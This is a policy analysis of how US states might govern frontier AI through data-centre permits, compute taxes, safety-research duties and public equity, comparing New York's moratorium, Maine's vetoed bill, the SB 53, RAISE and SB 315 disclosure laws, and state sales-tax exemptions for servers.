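# Alternatives to data-centre moratoria for governing frontier AI: compute taxes, in-state safety-research requirements and public equity for permits

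## What a frontier AI developer needs from a state

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best-known American examples are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. To train and run their models, these companies need compute, meaning chips and the computing power they supply. Most of that compute sits in data centres, which in the United States usually need permission from a state, county or town. Many of these governments have responded to the building boom with a moratorium, a temporary halt to permits for new data centres or to their construction. New York's governor ordered one in 2026.

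Instead of imposing a data-centre moratorium, a state could tax compute, require developers to spend part of their compute on safety research within its borders, or take a public ownership stake in return for a permit. How well any of these would work depends mainly on what the developer needs from the state and which company signs the agreement.

### From land purchase to operation

MultiState's *State Data Center Policy 101* (2025), a guide from a firm that tracks state legislation, defines a data centre as a facility that houses computer systems and related components, such as servers, storage and routers. Data centres have existed for decades, but AI has made them larger, so more officials now have a say in them.

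A company building a data centre first buys a site, or an option on one, and then has to satisfy the local zoning code. Data centres often go into industrial zones, but because they differ from other industrial buildings, they often need a special use permit, which a zoning commission grants only after reviewing the project. In spring 2026 the County Commission of Box Elder, Utah, voted unanimously to advance a 40,000-acre data centre despite local protests, according to The Regulatory Review's *Jockeying for Control of AI Data Centers*. Some municipalities elsewhere have banned data centres. But localities get their power over land from the state, which can take it back. A recent West Virginia law, for example, forbids counties and municipalities to limit the creation of data centres "in any way". If the site is public land, the government is also the landlord and can put terms in the lease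 that a zoning board would have no authority to impose.

A data centre also needs environmental permits. Its backup generators often burn diesel, so the operator needs an air permit, usually from the state's environmental agency. Most centres use thousands of gallons of water a day for cooling, and in 2025 Minnesota passed a law that created a separate water-use permit process for data centres. A company can rely less on water permits by choosing liquid cooling, which needs much less water because it carries heat away without evaporation.

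The need for a grid connection is harder to design around. The Regulatory Review notes that in some states an energy commission decides where large consumers may connect and so, in effect, where they may build. State law and regulators also affect what these customers pay. Utilities charge special rates to "large load" customers, and according to MultiState those rates begin on average at 64 megawatts. Utah's definition starts at 100 megawatts, a tenth of what the biggest new campuses need. In 2025 Maryland passed a law to keep data centres' energy costs off other customers' bills.

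A state can also impose costs through delay, without refusing anything. The Information, a technology news outlet, listed grid connection and local approval among the causes of late data-centre openings, along with the wait for gas turbines and trouble with cooling systems. It said that a longer wait makes a data centre more expensive and a return harder to earn. The research organisation Epoch AI tracks large sites through satellite images and permits. Its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gives a range of 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to one gigawatt of power. Six months of extra review would be a serious delay on that schedule.

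Favourable tax treatment is the last item, and the only one a data centre can run without. Thirty-eight states offer data centres some form of tax incentive, most commonly a sales-tax exemption on equipment. Epoch AI sets sales tax at zero in its model of a typical facility's costs because most states exempt data-centre equipment. Servers go out of date within a few years, and the owner benefits from the exemption each time it replaces them. The exemption is therefore one of the few sources of leverage a state still has after the building opens, whereas zoning approval provides little leverage once the commission has granted it.

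### Who owns the building and who trains the model

At least four kinds of company can be involved in one data centre. A landlord owns the land and perhaps the shell of the building. A cloud operator fills it with servers and sells computing power. A project company, which exists only to own this data centre, holds the permits and often the debt. The AI developer rents the computing power and decides what to train on it.

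Sometimes one corporate group fills every role. Meta, for example, is building the Prometheus campus and also trains models. In other cases, companies divide the roles. At a site in New Carlisle that Epoch AI lists as "Anthropic–Amazon", Amazon operates the data centre and Anthropic uses it.

A data-centre permit binds the company that applies for it. That suits conditions on noise, water or generators, because the applicant controls the site. But a condition on how a model is tested before release may bind a property company that has never trained a model and has no right to inspect its tenant's work. The state could require the property company to pass the condition on through its lease, but enforcement would then depend on a private contract, and the tenant could decline to sign and rent elsewhere. Public equity raises the same difficulty, since a share in the company that owns the site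 is a share in a building and its rent, and gives the state no vote in how the AI developer is run.

### Training, inference and distance

Developers use compute to train models and to run the finished models for users, which is called inference. During training, the developer's software processes enormous quantities of data and adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve its outputs. The usual measure of a training run is its total number of FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. For inference, the usual measure is the token, a unit of text that is roughly a short word or part of one. AI companies meter and sell the use of their models by the token.

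Developers can easily train models far from people. The chips in a training run constantly exchange data, so they need fast links to one another, but no customer is waiting for a response. A developer can train in whatever state offers cheap power and a quick permit, then send the finished model anywhere as a file.

Some inference is less mobile. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a data centre 3,000 kilometres away adds some 30 milliseconds to each round trip, before any delay in the network equipment. These delays add up in a live voice conversation or in software that steers a machine, but a user who waits several seconds for a written answer will not notice them, and they do not matter for work that runs overnight. The share of inference that has to stay near its users is therefore smaller than one might expect, and a state that taxes or burdens computing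 has to account for relocation, the movement of computing or investment to another state or country in response to a rule.

The boundary between training a model and serving customers has also blurred. In reinforcement learning, a training method in which the model attempts tasks and is adjusted according to the results, much of the computing goes to generating tokens. A meter on the chips could not easily distinguish this from serving customers.

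### Rules on developers instead of buildings

A state can also bypass the data centre and regulate companies that offer their models to its residents. Three states have done so, starting with California. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, after vetoing a stricter predecessor, SB 1047 (Goodwin law firm, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025).

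SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A "large frontier developer" is a company that has trained such a model, or begun to, and that together with its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding calendar year. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, known as SB 315, use the same compute and revenue thresholds.

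The compute threshold will soon cover many more models. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* counts only a handful of models above 10²⁶ operations today and cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. A rough calculation supports the same conclusion. Epoch AI forecast that xAI's Colossus 2 would hold the equivalent of 1.4 million H100s, an Nvidia chip that performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak. If training achieved 40% of that peak, the site would cross the threshold in about two days. The revenue threshold will therefore become increasingly important for singling out the largest companies. California's legislature seems to have expected such changes, since SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions every year, with the first due by 1 January 2027.

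All three laws mainly require disclosure. A large frontier developer must publish and follow a safety framework, which explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. The laws define this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Only certain kinds of incident count, such as a model helping with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. The developer must also publish a report with each new model, send the state regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally, and report serious safety incidents.

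| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 29 September 2025 | December 2025; amendments 27 March 2026 | 6 July 2026 |
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 |
| Time to report a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Registration | None | Disclosure statement, renewed every two years | Disclosure statement, renewed every year |
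| Charge on developers | None | Share of the regulator's costs | Share of the regulator's costs |
| Independent audit | None | None | Yearly from 2028 |
| Position in December 2026 | In force | Registration open, due by 1 January | Enacted, not yet in effect |

New York's original bill was broader. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it, she complained of obligations "without adequate specificity", and the amendments of March 2026 brought it close to California's model, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reports that the registration portal is open and that the Attorney General announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November 2026. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that a new centre at Binghamton University, funded by $55 million in donations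 and capital, will independently evaluate advanced AI systems and help review the companies' frameworks.

Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* points out that Illinois is the first state to require independent safety audits. Illinois's registration and incident-reporting duties start in January 2027, the date The Paypers gives for both the New York and Illinois regimes, but the more demanding duties, the framework and the audit, start a year later. The Illinois law, SB 315, also gives the state exclusive power to regulate frontier models, so Chicago could not write its own rules for them. The clause does not mention land use, so Illinois towns presumably keep their usual say over where data centres can be built.

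The great advantage of these laws over a permit is their reach. New York's applies to any frontier model "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state. It covers a developer with no server or office in New York if New Yorkers use its model. The developer could not avoid the law by moving a data centre to Texas; it would have to give up its customers in New York.

The three laws demand little of developers. None of them limits the size of training runs, taxes them or requires safety research. In New York and Illinois the maximum penalty for the main violations is $1 million for a first offence and $3 million for each later one, which is small for a company with revenue above $500 million. The registration clauses may matter more in the long run. From January 2027 no large frontier developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in either state without filing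 a current disclosure statement and paying its share of the regulator's costs. Developers don't need the regulator's approval, but this is the closest thing in present state law to a permit for the developer itself, and a legislature could add further conditions to it. Congress could prevent that. A House discussion draft of June 2026 would bar states for three years from regulating how AI systems are built, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

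The Constitution limits both routes. It gives Congress the power to regulate trade among the states, and courts have held that this also restricts what states can do, even where Congress has passed no law. Under this doctrine, known as the dormant Commerce Clause, courts almost always strike down state laws that discriminate against out-of-state businesses in favour of local ones. They usually uphold a law that treats both alike, unless its burden on interstate trade is clearly excessive relative to its local benefits. States have more freedom when they act as a buyer, seller or landlord than when they regulate, and Congress can authorise state laws that the doctrine would otherwise forbid. A rule that every developer must report its safety incidents, wherever it has its headquarters, is therefore much easier to defend in court than a rule that developers must bring work into the state.

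### What a state might want

A state that wants to govern frontier AI may have any of four goals, and a policy that serves one may do nothing for another. The first is to slow the growth of frontier AI, which requires slower growth in the total compute available to developers, so moving a campus to another state does not count. The second is to produce safety knowledge, meaning research on how to test and control advanced models, in a form that people outside the company can use. The third is to raise public money, which should be measured after subtracting any investment and tax revenue that the state drives away. The fourth is to give the public a say in developers' decisions, such as what to train and when to release it, well beyond a say in where data centres are built.

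These goals can conflict. If a tax slows AI, it raises less revenue, and a government that comes to rely on that revenue has a reason to want more data centres.

Most states have been pursuing none of the four, except perhaps revenue. They act because of how data centres affect local electricity bills and water supplies. Of the 267 data-centre bills that state lawmakers considered in 2025, MultiState counted 126 on energy use. Bernard (2026), in *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge*, reviewed the bills of the 2026 legislatures and found that almost 90% tried to tackle or investigate the problems of data centres, or at least showed less enthusiasm for them. New or larger incentives were the subject of 11%, down from 32% in his review a year earlier. By the end of July 2026, 47 of these measures had passed, of which 16 imposed new regulations and 9 cut back existing incentives.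 Bernard adds that opposition to AI as a product motivates some of the activists who fight data centres, but that this issue is "almost entirely absent" from the state bills.

Democrats will hold 30 governorships after the November 2026 midterms, and Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, think that states may move faster than Congress. They cite an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres were a major factor in their vote. But the poll combined the two, so it doesn't show how many of those voters were thinking of AI models and how many of their electricity bills.

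### The reference campus

Comparing a tax with a research duty or an ownership share requires a common object. Take a hypothetical campus with one gigawatt of server capacity, the reference campus. Averaged over the year, and with cooling included, it draws 80% of that gigawatt:

1,000 megawatts × 8,760 hours × 0.80 ≈ 7.0 million megawatt-hours a year.

The 80% figure is a reasonable assumption. In Epoch AI's cost model, the servers run at 71% of capacity, and cooling and other overheads add 14% to their consumption, so the whole facility uses an average of 81% of the servers' capacity. The grid connection would have to be larger than this average suggests, since the facility's peak capacity is typically about 1.3 times that of the servers. Projects of roughly this size exist. Quartz (2026), drawing on Epoch AI's research, reported that five sites of a gigawatt or more, each with a different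 operator, should come online during 2026.

Epoch AI estimates the capital cost of an AI data centre at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power. Of this, $30 billion, or 68%, goes on chips, servers and other computing hardware, and $14 billion on everything else, from the land to the cooling plant. A lower figure of about $30 billion is also quoted, but it is per gigawatt of total facility power, which supports fewer servers. Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt* reports a somewhat higher estimate by Foxconn's chairman, Young Liu, of up to $47 billion with Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin chips. His estimate includes 3,557 server racks at about $9.1 million each, which come to $32 billion, or 69% of the total, close to Epoch AI's 68% for computing hardware.

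The campus costs about $8.5 billion a year on Epoch AI's model, including running costs and capital costs spread over the life of the equipment. Electricity accounts for 7% of that, or about $585 million for 7.0 million megawatt-hours at the model's price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour. Each further cent per kilowatt-hour would add $70 million. Liu's estimate of the electricity bill is much higher, at $1.3 billion a year, but even he puts hardware depreciation at six times the cost of power. The largest uncertainty is how long the chips stay useful. Epoch AI puts the annual cost at about $13 billion if the computing equipment lasts three years and $7 billion if it lasts seven, a difference about ten times the campus's electricity bill at the model's price.

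## New York's moratorium and Maine's vetoed bill

The reference campus could not currently get the state permits it would need in New York. On 14 July 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul signed Executive Order No. 62, which imposed the first statewide moratorium on large data centres. The legislature had passed a broader bill almost six weeks earlier, which Hochul has neither signed nor vetoed. Maine's legislature had passed a moratorium bill in April, but the governor vetoed it.

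### The order and the bill in New York

The order requires the state's Department of Environmental Conservation to hold all applications for discretionary permits to build or expand a data centre that uses, or could use, 50 megawatts or more. According to Davis Polk's *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026), a law firm's summary, this covers applications filed after 14 July and earlier ones that the department had not yet declared complete. A permit is discretionary if officials must use judgement in deciding whether to grant it. Developers can still use routine procedures, such as a registration or coverage under an existing general permit for water discharges. These might be enough for a small site, but probably not for a gigawatt campus with hundreds of diesel generators. The order exempts data centres used mainly for manufacturing, research, education or medical care, including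 Empire AI, the state's own computing consortium for research.

The order also does not cover local permits, but towns have been acting on their own. The Rockefeller Institute's *Updates on the Cloud* describes a town board that voted unanimously for a moratorium at a meeting where more than 350 residents opposed a proposed 300-megawatt data centre.

The pause lasts until the Department of Public Service, which oversees utilities, files a final environmental impact statement on data centres across the state, together with its findings. The order has no end date, although Hochul's office describes the pause as lasting up to a year. Law firms disagree about whether the department has a deadline. Kosek and Lee (2026), in *New York Imposes One-Year Moratorium On Data Center Construction*, say that the statement is due within 12 months, while Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large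 Data Center Permitting* (2026) finds no fixed deadline. Both agree that the pause ends when the department files, so a late study would prolong it.

The New York State Assembly's *Responsible Data Center Development Act* (2026) would stop the environmental department from approving data centres of 20 megawatts or more for one year, even through a simple registration, which the executive order still allows. The bill would also require a public hearing at least three months before any later permit, and separate electricity and water rates so that other customers don't pay the cost of serving large data centres. DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026) notes that some of the bill's other duties start at 1 or 5 megawatts.

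The bill is weaker in one respect. It exempts any project that starts construction by the day it takes effect, so each month without a signature gives developers more time to break ground. Its moratorium would also end a year after the governor signs it, but the final environmental report, which is supposed to recommend new rules, would be due only after eighteen months. The department could start issuing permits again six months before finishing the study that justified the pause. Hochul's order avoids this problem because its pause lasts until the study is finished.

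In December 2026 the bill is still not law. WXXI News' *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (2026) reported on 23 November that Hochul had until the end of the year to sign or veto it. On 2 December it was still making its way to her desk (Dalban, 2026, *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far*). Mintz's *New York Legislature Passes First-In-The-Nation Data Center Moratorium, Awaiting Governor's Signature* (2026) explains that a bill delivered after the legislature has adjourned fails if the governor leaves it unsigned for 30 days. If she signed at the end of December, the bill's moratorium would run about five months past July 2027, when her office expects the order to end.

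In May Hochul said a full moratorium was not under discussion, but by the autumn she was campaigning on one, as a reporter recalled in WAMC's *WNYC's Jon Campbell discusses how Gov. Hochul has positioned herself* (2026).

### Maine and the federal bill

Maine's bill, LD 307, would have stopped permits for data centres above 20 megawatts until November 2027. Governor Janet Mills vetoed it on 24 April 2026. According to Reuters' *Factbox-A dozen US states weigh data center curbs; Maine governor vetoes bill* (2026), she said it would have disrupted jobs tied to a project already under way. Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026) adds that the project had strong community support and that the bill did not exempt it. Mills does not seem to have objected to a pause in itself, and Energy Central, an energy-industry site, had earlier reported that she voiced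 support for the bill. The legislature failed to override the veto. The law firm McGuireWoods (2026) reports that Mills then signed a law barring data centres from the state's business development tax incentives, and created an advisory council on long-term policy.

Neither state's measure concerns AI models, but the federal AI Data Center Moratorium Act (S. 4214) does. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced it in March 2026, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez supports it in the House. It would pause data-centre construction until Congress passes comprehensive AI legislation. According to Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy*, a critical essay by Nat Purser of the advocacy group Public Knowledge, that legislation must include government review of AI products before their release, policies against job displacement, protection from higher electricity rates, a community veto over data centres,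 a ban on subsidies and a requirement to use union labour. A strong AI safety law would therefore not end the pause by itself.

| | New York order | New York bill | Maine LD 307 | Federal S. 4214 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres covered | 50 MW or more | 20 MW or more | Above 20 MW | Above 20 MW with high-performance racks or liquid cooling; also sites that develop or run AI at scale |
| What stops | Discretionary state environmental permits | All approvals from the state environmental department | Permits | Construction |
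| What ends the pause | Final impact statement and findings | One year from signature | November 2027 | Comprehensive AI legislation |
| Position in December 2026 | In force | Passed, awaiting the governor's decision | Vetoed, override failed | Introduced, not passed |

The federal bill has gained little traction, according to Brookings, though Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House energy committee, has since called for a national moratorium. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

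### The November votes and Texas

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres and favoured new limits or requirements in 40 of them, according to the complete count reported in National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a requirement for public hearings on large industrial projects. Earlier reports gave totals from just under 40 to 45 measures. Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* reports that Ohio had 20 measures, including outright bans in the cities of Urbana and Hubbard that passed with 76% and 77% of the vote.

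Many of these measures apply only above a threshold, often 25 megawatts, or for a limited period such as 180 days. Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) overstated their effect when it said that voters outside Harwood had either banned construction or halted all planned facilities. The difference between a cap and a ban matters less for frontier AI, because a 25-megawatt cap leaves room for an ordinary server hall but only a fortieth of the reference campus. A developer planning a gigawatt site would treat the cap as a ban.

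The result of the Texas governor's race could matter more than all 41 measures, because a quarter of the country's planned AI infrastructure is due to go there, according to a CNN report cited by Bickerton (2026) in *Texas hits brakes on data centers*. Gina Hinojosa, who defeated Governor Greg Abbott and takes office on 19 January 2027, has promised to block all data-centre approvals until the legislature passes laws to protect Texans. Abbott had already halted new grid connections on 3 August, when the grid operator was tracking more than 400 gigawatts of data-centre requests, and he later paused air permits, according to CNA's *Texas data centers face uncertain future after Hinojosa wins governor's race*. Some of his measures were due to expire around the end of 2026.

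Hinojosa will have a Democratic majority in the state House, but Infobae's *Texas mantendrá congelados los nuevos centros de datos* (2026) notes that the length of the halt will depend on negotiations with the legislature and the extent of her legal powers. In return, she wants terms on water, electricity bills, tax incentives and union labour, and an end to confidentiality agreements. Like New York, Texas could end up with a long pause and no new rule about AI models.

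### Whether a pause limits compute

A moratorium works as AI governance only if it reduces the total compute available to developers, the reduction slows the development of frontier models, and governments use the delay to make rules for AI. Purser calls this a "double-bank shot" because lawmakers restrict buildings in the hope of limiting compute and, through that, what models can do.

New York's order has little effect on total compute because the state has little of it. Reuters' *New York becomes the first state to impose a data center moratorium* (2026) reports that the state has more than 130 data centres, compared with over 600 in Virginia and about 500 in Texas, and that expensive land and tight power supplies had already kept many developers away. The number of buildings is a poor measure of capacity, since one new campus can have more than dozens of old server halls combined. Requests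 for grid connections are a better guide to future growth, and New York has nearly 12 gigawatts of them, about 3% of the 400 gigawatts in Texas. In both states, developers never build many of the projects in these queues. The order also does not affect data centres that are already operating.

A blocked project can also move. Digital Realty, a data-centre operator, told Reuters that the order would probably push investment out of New York. Purser cites the precedent of Singapore, which paused new data centres from 2019 to 2022 while Microsoft, Google and Amazon's cloud business committed billions of dollars to Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia. This is good evidence that construction moves, but the pause may still have reduced or delayed the region's total capacity.

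How much compute a pause removes depends on what is scarce. If developers are short of chips, a pause in one state removes almost nothing, because the chips meant for New York are installed elsewhere. If they are short of sites with power, each blocked site reduces their compute until they find another. Suppose New York blocks the reference campus for a year and the developer needs six months to get an equivalent site in Ohio. The loss is half a gigawatt-year of computing, and it is temporary. Grid connections and local approval have already delayed data centres, so sites are evidently scarce at least some of the time.

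A halt in Texas would therefore have a much larger effect than New York's, and would make New York's more effective by removing an obvious place for projects to relocate. But each state that joins also gives the remaining states more to gain by staying out, since they can attract the projects that others turn away. Purser expects these holdouts to be the more conservative and loosely regulated states. S. 4214 would address relocation within the country by applying nationwide, and relocation abroad by restricting exports of computing hardware to countries without comparable AI rules. Purser objects that most of those rules have nothing to do with AI safety, and that the United States would be using its leverage over the chip supply for domestic priorities.

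The order's 50-megawatt threshold leaves another gap. Davis Polk suggests that clients consider whether they can restructure a project to stay below it. Splitting one campus into smaller buildings would not work, because the order counts facilities on the same or adjoining land together. But a developer could spread the gigawatt over 21 separate sites of about 48 megawatts each, which would be awkward for training but quite workable for inference.

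### From less compute to slower models

Even a real shortage of new data centres need not slow frontier AI companies at first, because they can shift existing compute from inference to training and outbid other users. National Law Review expects existing facilities to face less competition and perhaps charge higher rents as local limits spread. Purser estimates that AI made up about a quarter of data-centre workloads in 2025, so there is plenty of other computing for AI developers to displace, although older buildings often lack the power and cooling that AI chips need. A moratorium might reduce universities' and small firms' access to computing power before it reduced OpenAI's or Google's.

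If the largest training runs keep growing, they will eventually need campuses that don't yet exist, and a pause of several years across most of the country would probably slow them. But New York's order pauses new permits in only one state, for one year. A developer can keep producing frontier models during that year because a site like Colossus 2 can already pass the 10²⁶-operation threshold in about two days.

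### What governments do with the time

New York is using the delay to study electricity, water, air quality, noise and the effects on disadvantaged communities. The order also calls for a framework to help towns negotiate benefits from developers, and for officials to consider a fund through which data centres would pay for grid improvements. Hochul is separately seeking to repeal sales-tax exemptions for large data centres. These are reasonable responses to local complaints, but none affects how a company tests or releases a model. The state's rules on testing and release are in the RAISE Act and do not depend on the moratorium.

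Brookings and Purser both ask what a government will do with the time a moratorium gains. Brookings, which is mainly concerned with communities, thinks a moratorium can give them time to negotiate but says officials must also collect data and make the industry more open about its effects. It doesn't expect pauses to slow projects already under way. Purser wants Congress to govern AI directly, through whistleblower protections, stricter controls on chip exports and a safety institute with the authority to evaluate frontier models. On the evidence so far, her criticism fits the state moratoria even better than the bill she was attacking, S. 4214, which at least requires a law on AI before construction resumes.

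Many defenders of a pause have other aims. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, puts a statewide or regional moratorium first in a list of state policies ordered roughly from most to least powerful. It argues that a data centre affects places beyond the town or county that hosts it. NYPIRG, a New York campaign group, called the legislature's bill "the very minimum" and wanted time to assess the effects and hear from the public. New York's order serves those aims fairly well. It requires a study, a comment period and a hearing, and it gives the public more say over where companies build, though it gives them no say over what AI models those companies train.

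Some opponents of data centres do worry about the models. State Senator Rachel May described AI as a technology "that we cannot control" at an event in Syracuse, according to WRVO's *Speakers discuss AI data centers, battery-storage systems at Syracuse event* (2026). The 40 local votes are stronger evidence of public opposition than Hochul's re-election, because people choose a governor for many reasons. NYPIRG therefore goes too far in claiming that her re-election proves that New Yorkers largely oppose the expansion of AI data centres.

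A reader of Purser's essay defended the Sanders bill as a way to build a coalition, arguing that people who support it because of their electricity bills would hear about AI risk from someone who takes their own concern seriously, and that a later version could include better AI policy. This is plausible but hard to test. Purser worries that a moratorium led by progressives could make AI safety a left-wing cause when it needs support from both parties. Texas is mild evidence against this, since its Republican governor halted grid connections, although he did so because of concerns about power and water.

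### The pause as a bargaining position

The best argument for a pause may be that it gives a state bargaining power. A developer that can get a permit on ordinary terms has no reason to accept a research duty or hand over shares. If the state can credibly withhold the permit, the developer may accept these conditions to avoid delay.

New York can gain only a limited amount from that threat. If, for illustration, the reference campus earned 20% more than its annual cost of $8.5 billion, its profit would be $1.7 billion a year, and a developer would give up at most about that much to avoid a one-year pause. If the developer could open in another state after six months, it would offer New York at most about $850 million, plus any extra cost of the other site. A pause in Texas would raise this limit by making the developer's alternatives worse.

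The most a developer would offer also falls as the pause runs out. With three months left, the same developer would offer no more than about $425 million, and it might prefer to wait. An order that ends when an agency finishes its work therefore gives the state a stronger bargaining position than a bill with a known expiry date. A permanent ban gives it a weaker position than either, because nobody has a permit to offer. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban Them* (2026) describes a ten-year ban in Kansas on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day. Only another public vote can reverse the ban, so no official there could negotiate an exception.

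Purser thinks that a place which drives data centres away loses the influence that comes with hosting them. She is right about running facilities, since a state cannot tax or inspect one that is somewhere else. But a state can demand the most from a developer after the developer has chosen a site and before the state grants the permit.

The threat also has to be credible. In Maine, Mills vetoed a statewide moratorium over one project with local support, so a developer there could reasonably expect that promising jobs to a struggling town would be enough to avoid a moratorium. Hochul's order is more credible because it is already in force. But as the law firms describe it, the order has no procedure for releasing a project early if its developer accepts conditions, and the pause will end for every developer at once. New York would need a new law to trade permits for safety research or shares.

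## Taxes on data centres: withdrawn exemptions and Virginia's electricity tax

A moratorium affects only unbuilt data centres, while a tax can also apply to those already running, and a state can collect it without bargaining with each developer. The amount of a compute tax depends on the computing done or the computing equipment used. Most states already have a similar tax, the ordinary sales tax, but have chosen not to charge it on data centres.

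### The sales tax on servers

A sales tax takes a percentage of the price of goods. A buyer who orders from another state owes a matching use tax, so a company cannot avoid the charge by buying its servers elsewhere. The bill for an AI data centre would be large, because computing hardware makes up about 68% of the capital cost, by Epoch AI's estimate. In the Virginia Department of Taxation's *Biennial Data Center Retail Sales and Use Tax Exemption Report* (2026), data-centre operators reported investing $48.6 billion in Virginia in the 2025 fiscal year, of which $33.2 billion, also 68%, went on equipment and software that the state exempts.

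A sales tax on servers is already a rough tax on computing capacity, because a company that installs twice as many servers of the same kind pays twice as much tax. Virginia's exemption removes the sales tax on servers, routers, and the chillers and backup generators that support them, but not on general building improvements.

The exemption also covers every later upgrade and replacement. The department treats five years as the normal replacement cycle, though it notes that more companies now keep equipment longer. Most exemptions in Indiana run for 25 to 50 years (Smith and Bonilla Muñiz, 2026, *Indiana report details $825 million in data center tax breaks*), which would cover many generations of chips on a five-year cycle. Amazon has a 50-year exemption for its campus in New Carlisle, where Anthropic uses the computing power. Amazon's exemptions in Indiana rose from $50.5 million in 2024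 to $561 million in 2025, which at the state's 7% rate implies about $8 billion of untaxed purchases in one year.

### Exemptions that cost more than expected

When states adopted these exemptions, data centres mostly ran websites and streaming services, and legislators expected to lose little revenue. Ohio's exemption cost more than $1.5 billion in 2025, over ten times the original estimate, according to a Wall Street Journal article carried by the Hindustan Times. Governor Mike DeWine paused new applications in May 2026 after a local news outlet reported the size of the loss.

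Virginia's forecast was even further off. The Commonwealth Institute, which criticises the exemption, notes that in 2016 the state expected it to cost $56.6 million in the 2021 budget year, and that by 2025 the cost was about $1.9 billion. The institute calls this 900 times the estimate, but it is about 34 times. JLARC's *Economic Development Incentives 2025* (2025), an audit by the Virginia legislature's research agency, attributes the increase since 2021 partly to better reporting by companies and partly to new data centres. Other states may not know how much revenue they are losing. States Newsroom's *Many states don’t report losses from data center tax breaks, study says* (2026) cites a count of 14 states that disclose no figure.

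New Jersey offered a tax credit, which a company subtracts from the tax it owes. The state Senate voted unanimously for the $500 million programme in 2024, then voted 35 to 4 in 2026 to cancel the remaining $250 million.

Washington State has withdrawn part of its sales-tax exemption for data centres, and Governor Bob Ferguson wants the legislature to end the rest. Under a law he signed in spring 2026, operators have paid sales tax on replacement servers since 1 July (Plautz, 2026, *Washington state to end some data center tax incentives*). The remaining exemption covers the first servers in a new data centre and the labour of installing them. Robinson, in *Data Centers To Lose Out on Tax Breaks*, reports estimates that the law will raise $60 million a year and Ferguson's proposal more than $25 million. A coalition that wants a moratorium said the plan "falls far short", while Republican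 state senator Drew MacEwen said it signalled to businesses that they were not welcome.

The first step is more interesting for AI governance. An operator can greatly increase the computing power of an existing building by replacing old servers with new ones, and a tax on replacements covers these upgrades, while a moratorium on new permits usually doesn't.

| State | Reported cost of the tax break | Position in 2026 |
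|---|---|---|
| Ohio | Over $1.5 billion in 2025 | New applications paused in May |
| New Jersey | $500 million programme | Remaining $250 million cancelled |
| Washington | About $60 million a year for replacement servers; $25 million for the rest | First part ended on 1 July; governor proposes to end the second |
| Virginia | About $1.6 billion a year | Kept, with a new tax on electricity |
| Indiana | $825 million since 2019 | Kept |

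Of the 38 states with incentives, 28 considered reducing or ending them this year, according to Albany CEO's *Bloomberg Tax Report Examines Growing Debate Over State Data Center Tax Incentives* (2026). One reason is that data centres create few permanent jobs. The Washington State Legislature's *2026 tax preference review* (2026) found that operators and their tenants in three urban counties saved an estimated $42.4 million in tax and reported 53 new jobs, or about $800,000 a job. However, the review also found that the data centres paid more property tax after refurbishment.

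Some tax changes don't make large AI campuses more expensive. Bloomberg Government's *California Data Center Bill Shows Skepticism of Development Costs* (2026) describes a 2025 Florida law that ended the exemption for data centres under 100 megawatts. The reference campus would still qualify for the exemption, while a small operator would pay the full tax. A state trying to slow frontier AI would instead tax the large campuses and exempt the small operators.

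### Whether an exemption is a subsidy

Some economists and taxpayer groups think that states should never have taxed servers. In *Not All Data Center Tax Breaks Are Subsidies*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Michel (2026) argues that a generally available exemption for business inputs is not a subsidy, because it makes the tax system more neutral. The usual reasoning is that a sales tax should be charged once, to the final buyer. If a furniture maker pays tax on a saw and the customer pays tax on the table, the table's price already includes the tax on the saw, so the customer pays tax on a tax. Many states exempt factory machinery to prevent this, and on this view servers are an AI company's machinery. The National Taxpayers Union's *Sound Policies, Not Subsidies* agrees and calls the repeals "mistakes with generational consequences".

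This is a good argument for a general exemption, but many of the exemptions are not general. In Virginia, an operator must sign an agreement with the state's economic development agency and promise a minimum amount of investment and number of jobs. Indiana awards exemptions project by project, for varying lengths of time. Florida's exemption depends on size. A state that promises a company a 50-year exemption its smaller competitor cannot get is not treating the two neutrally.

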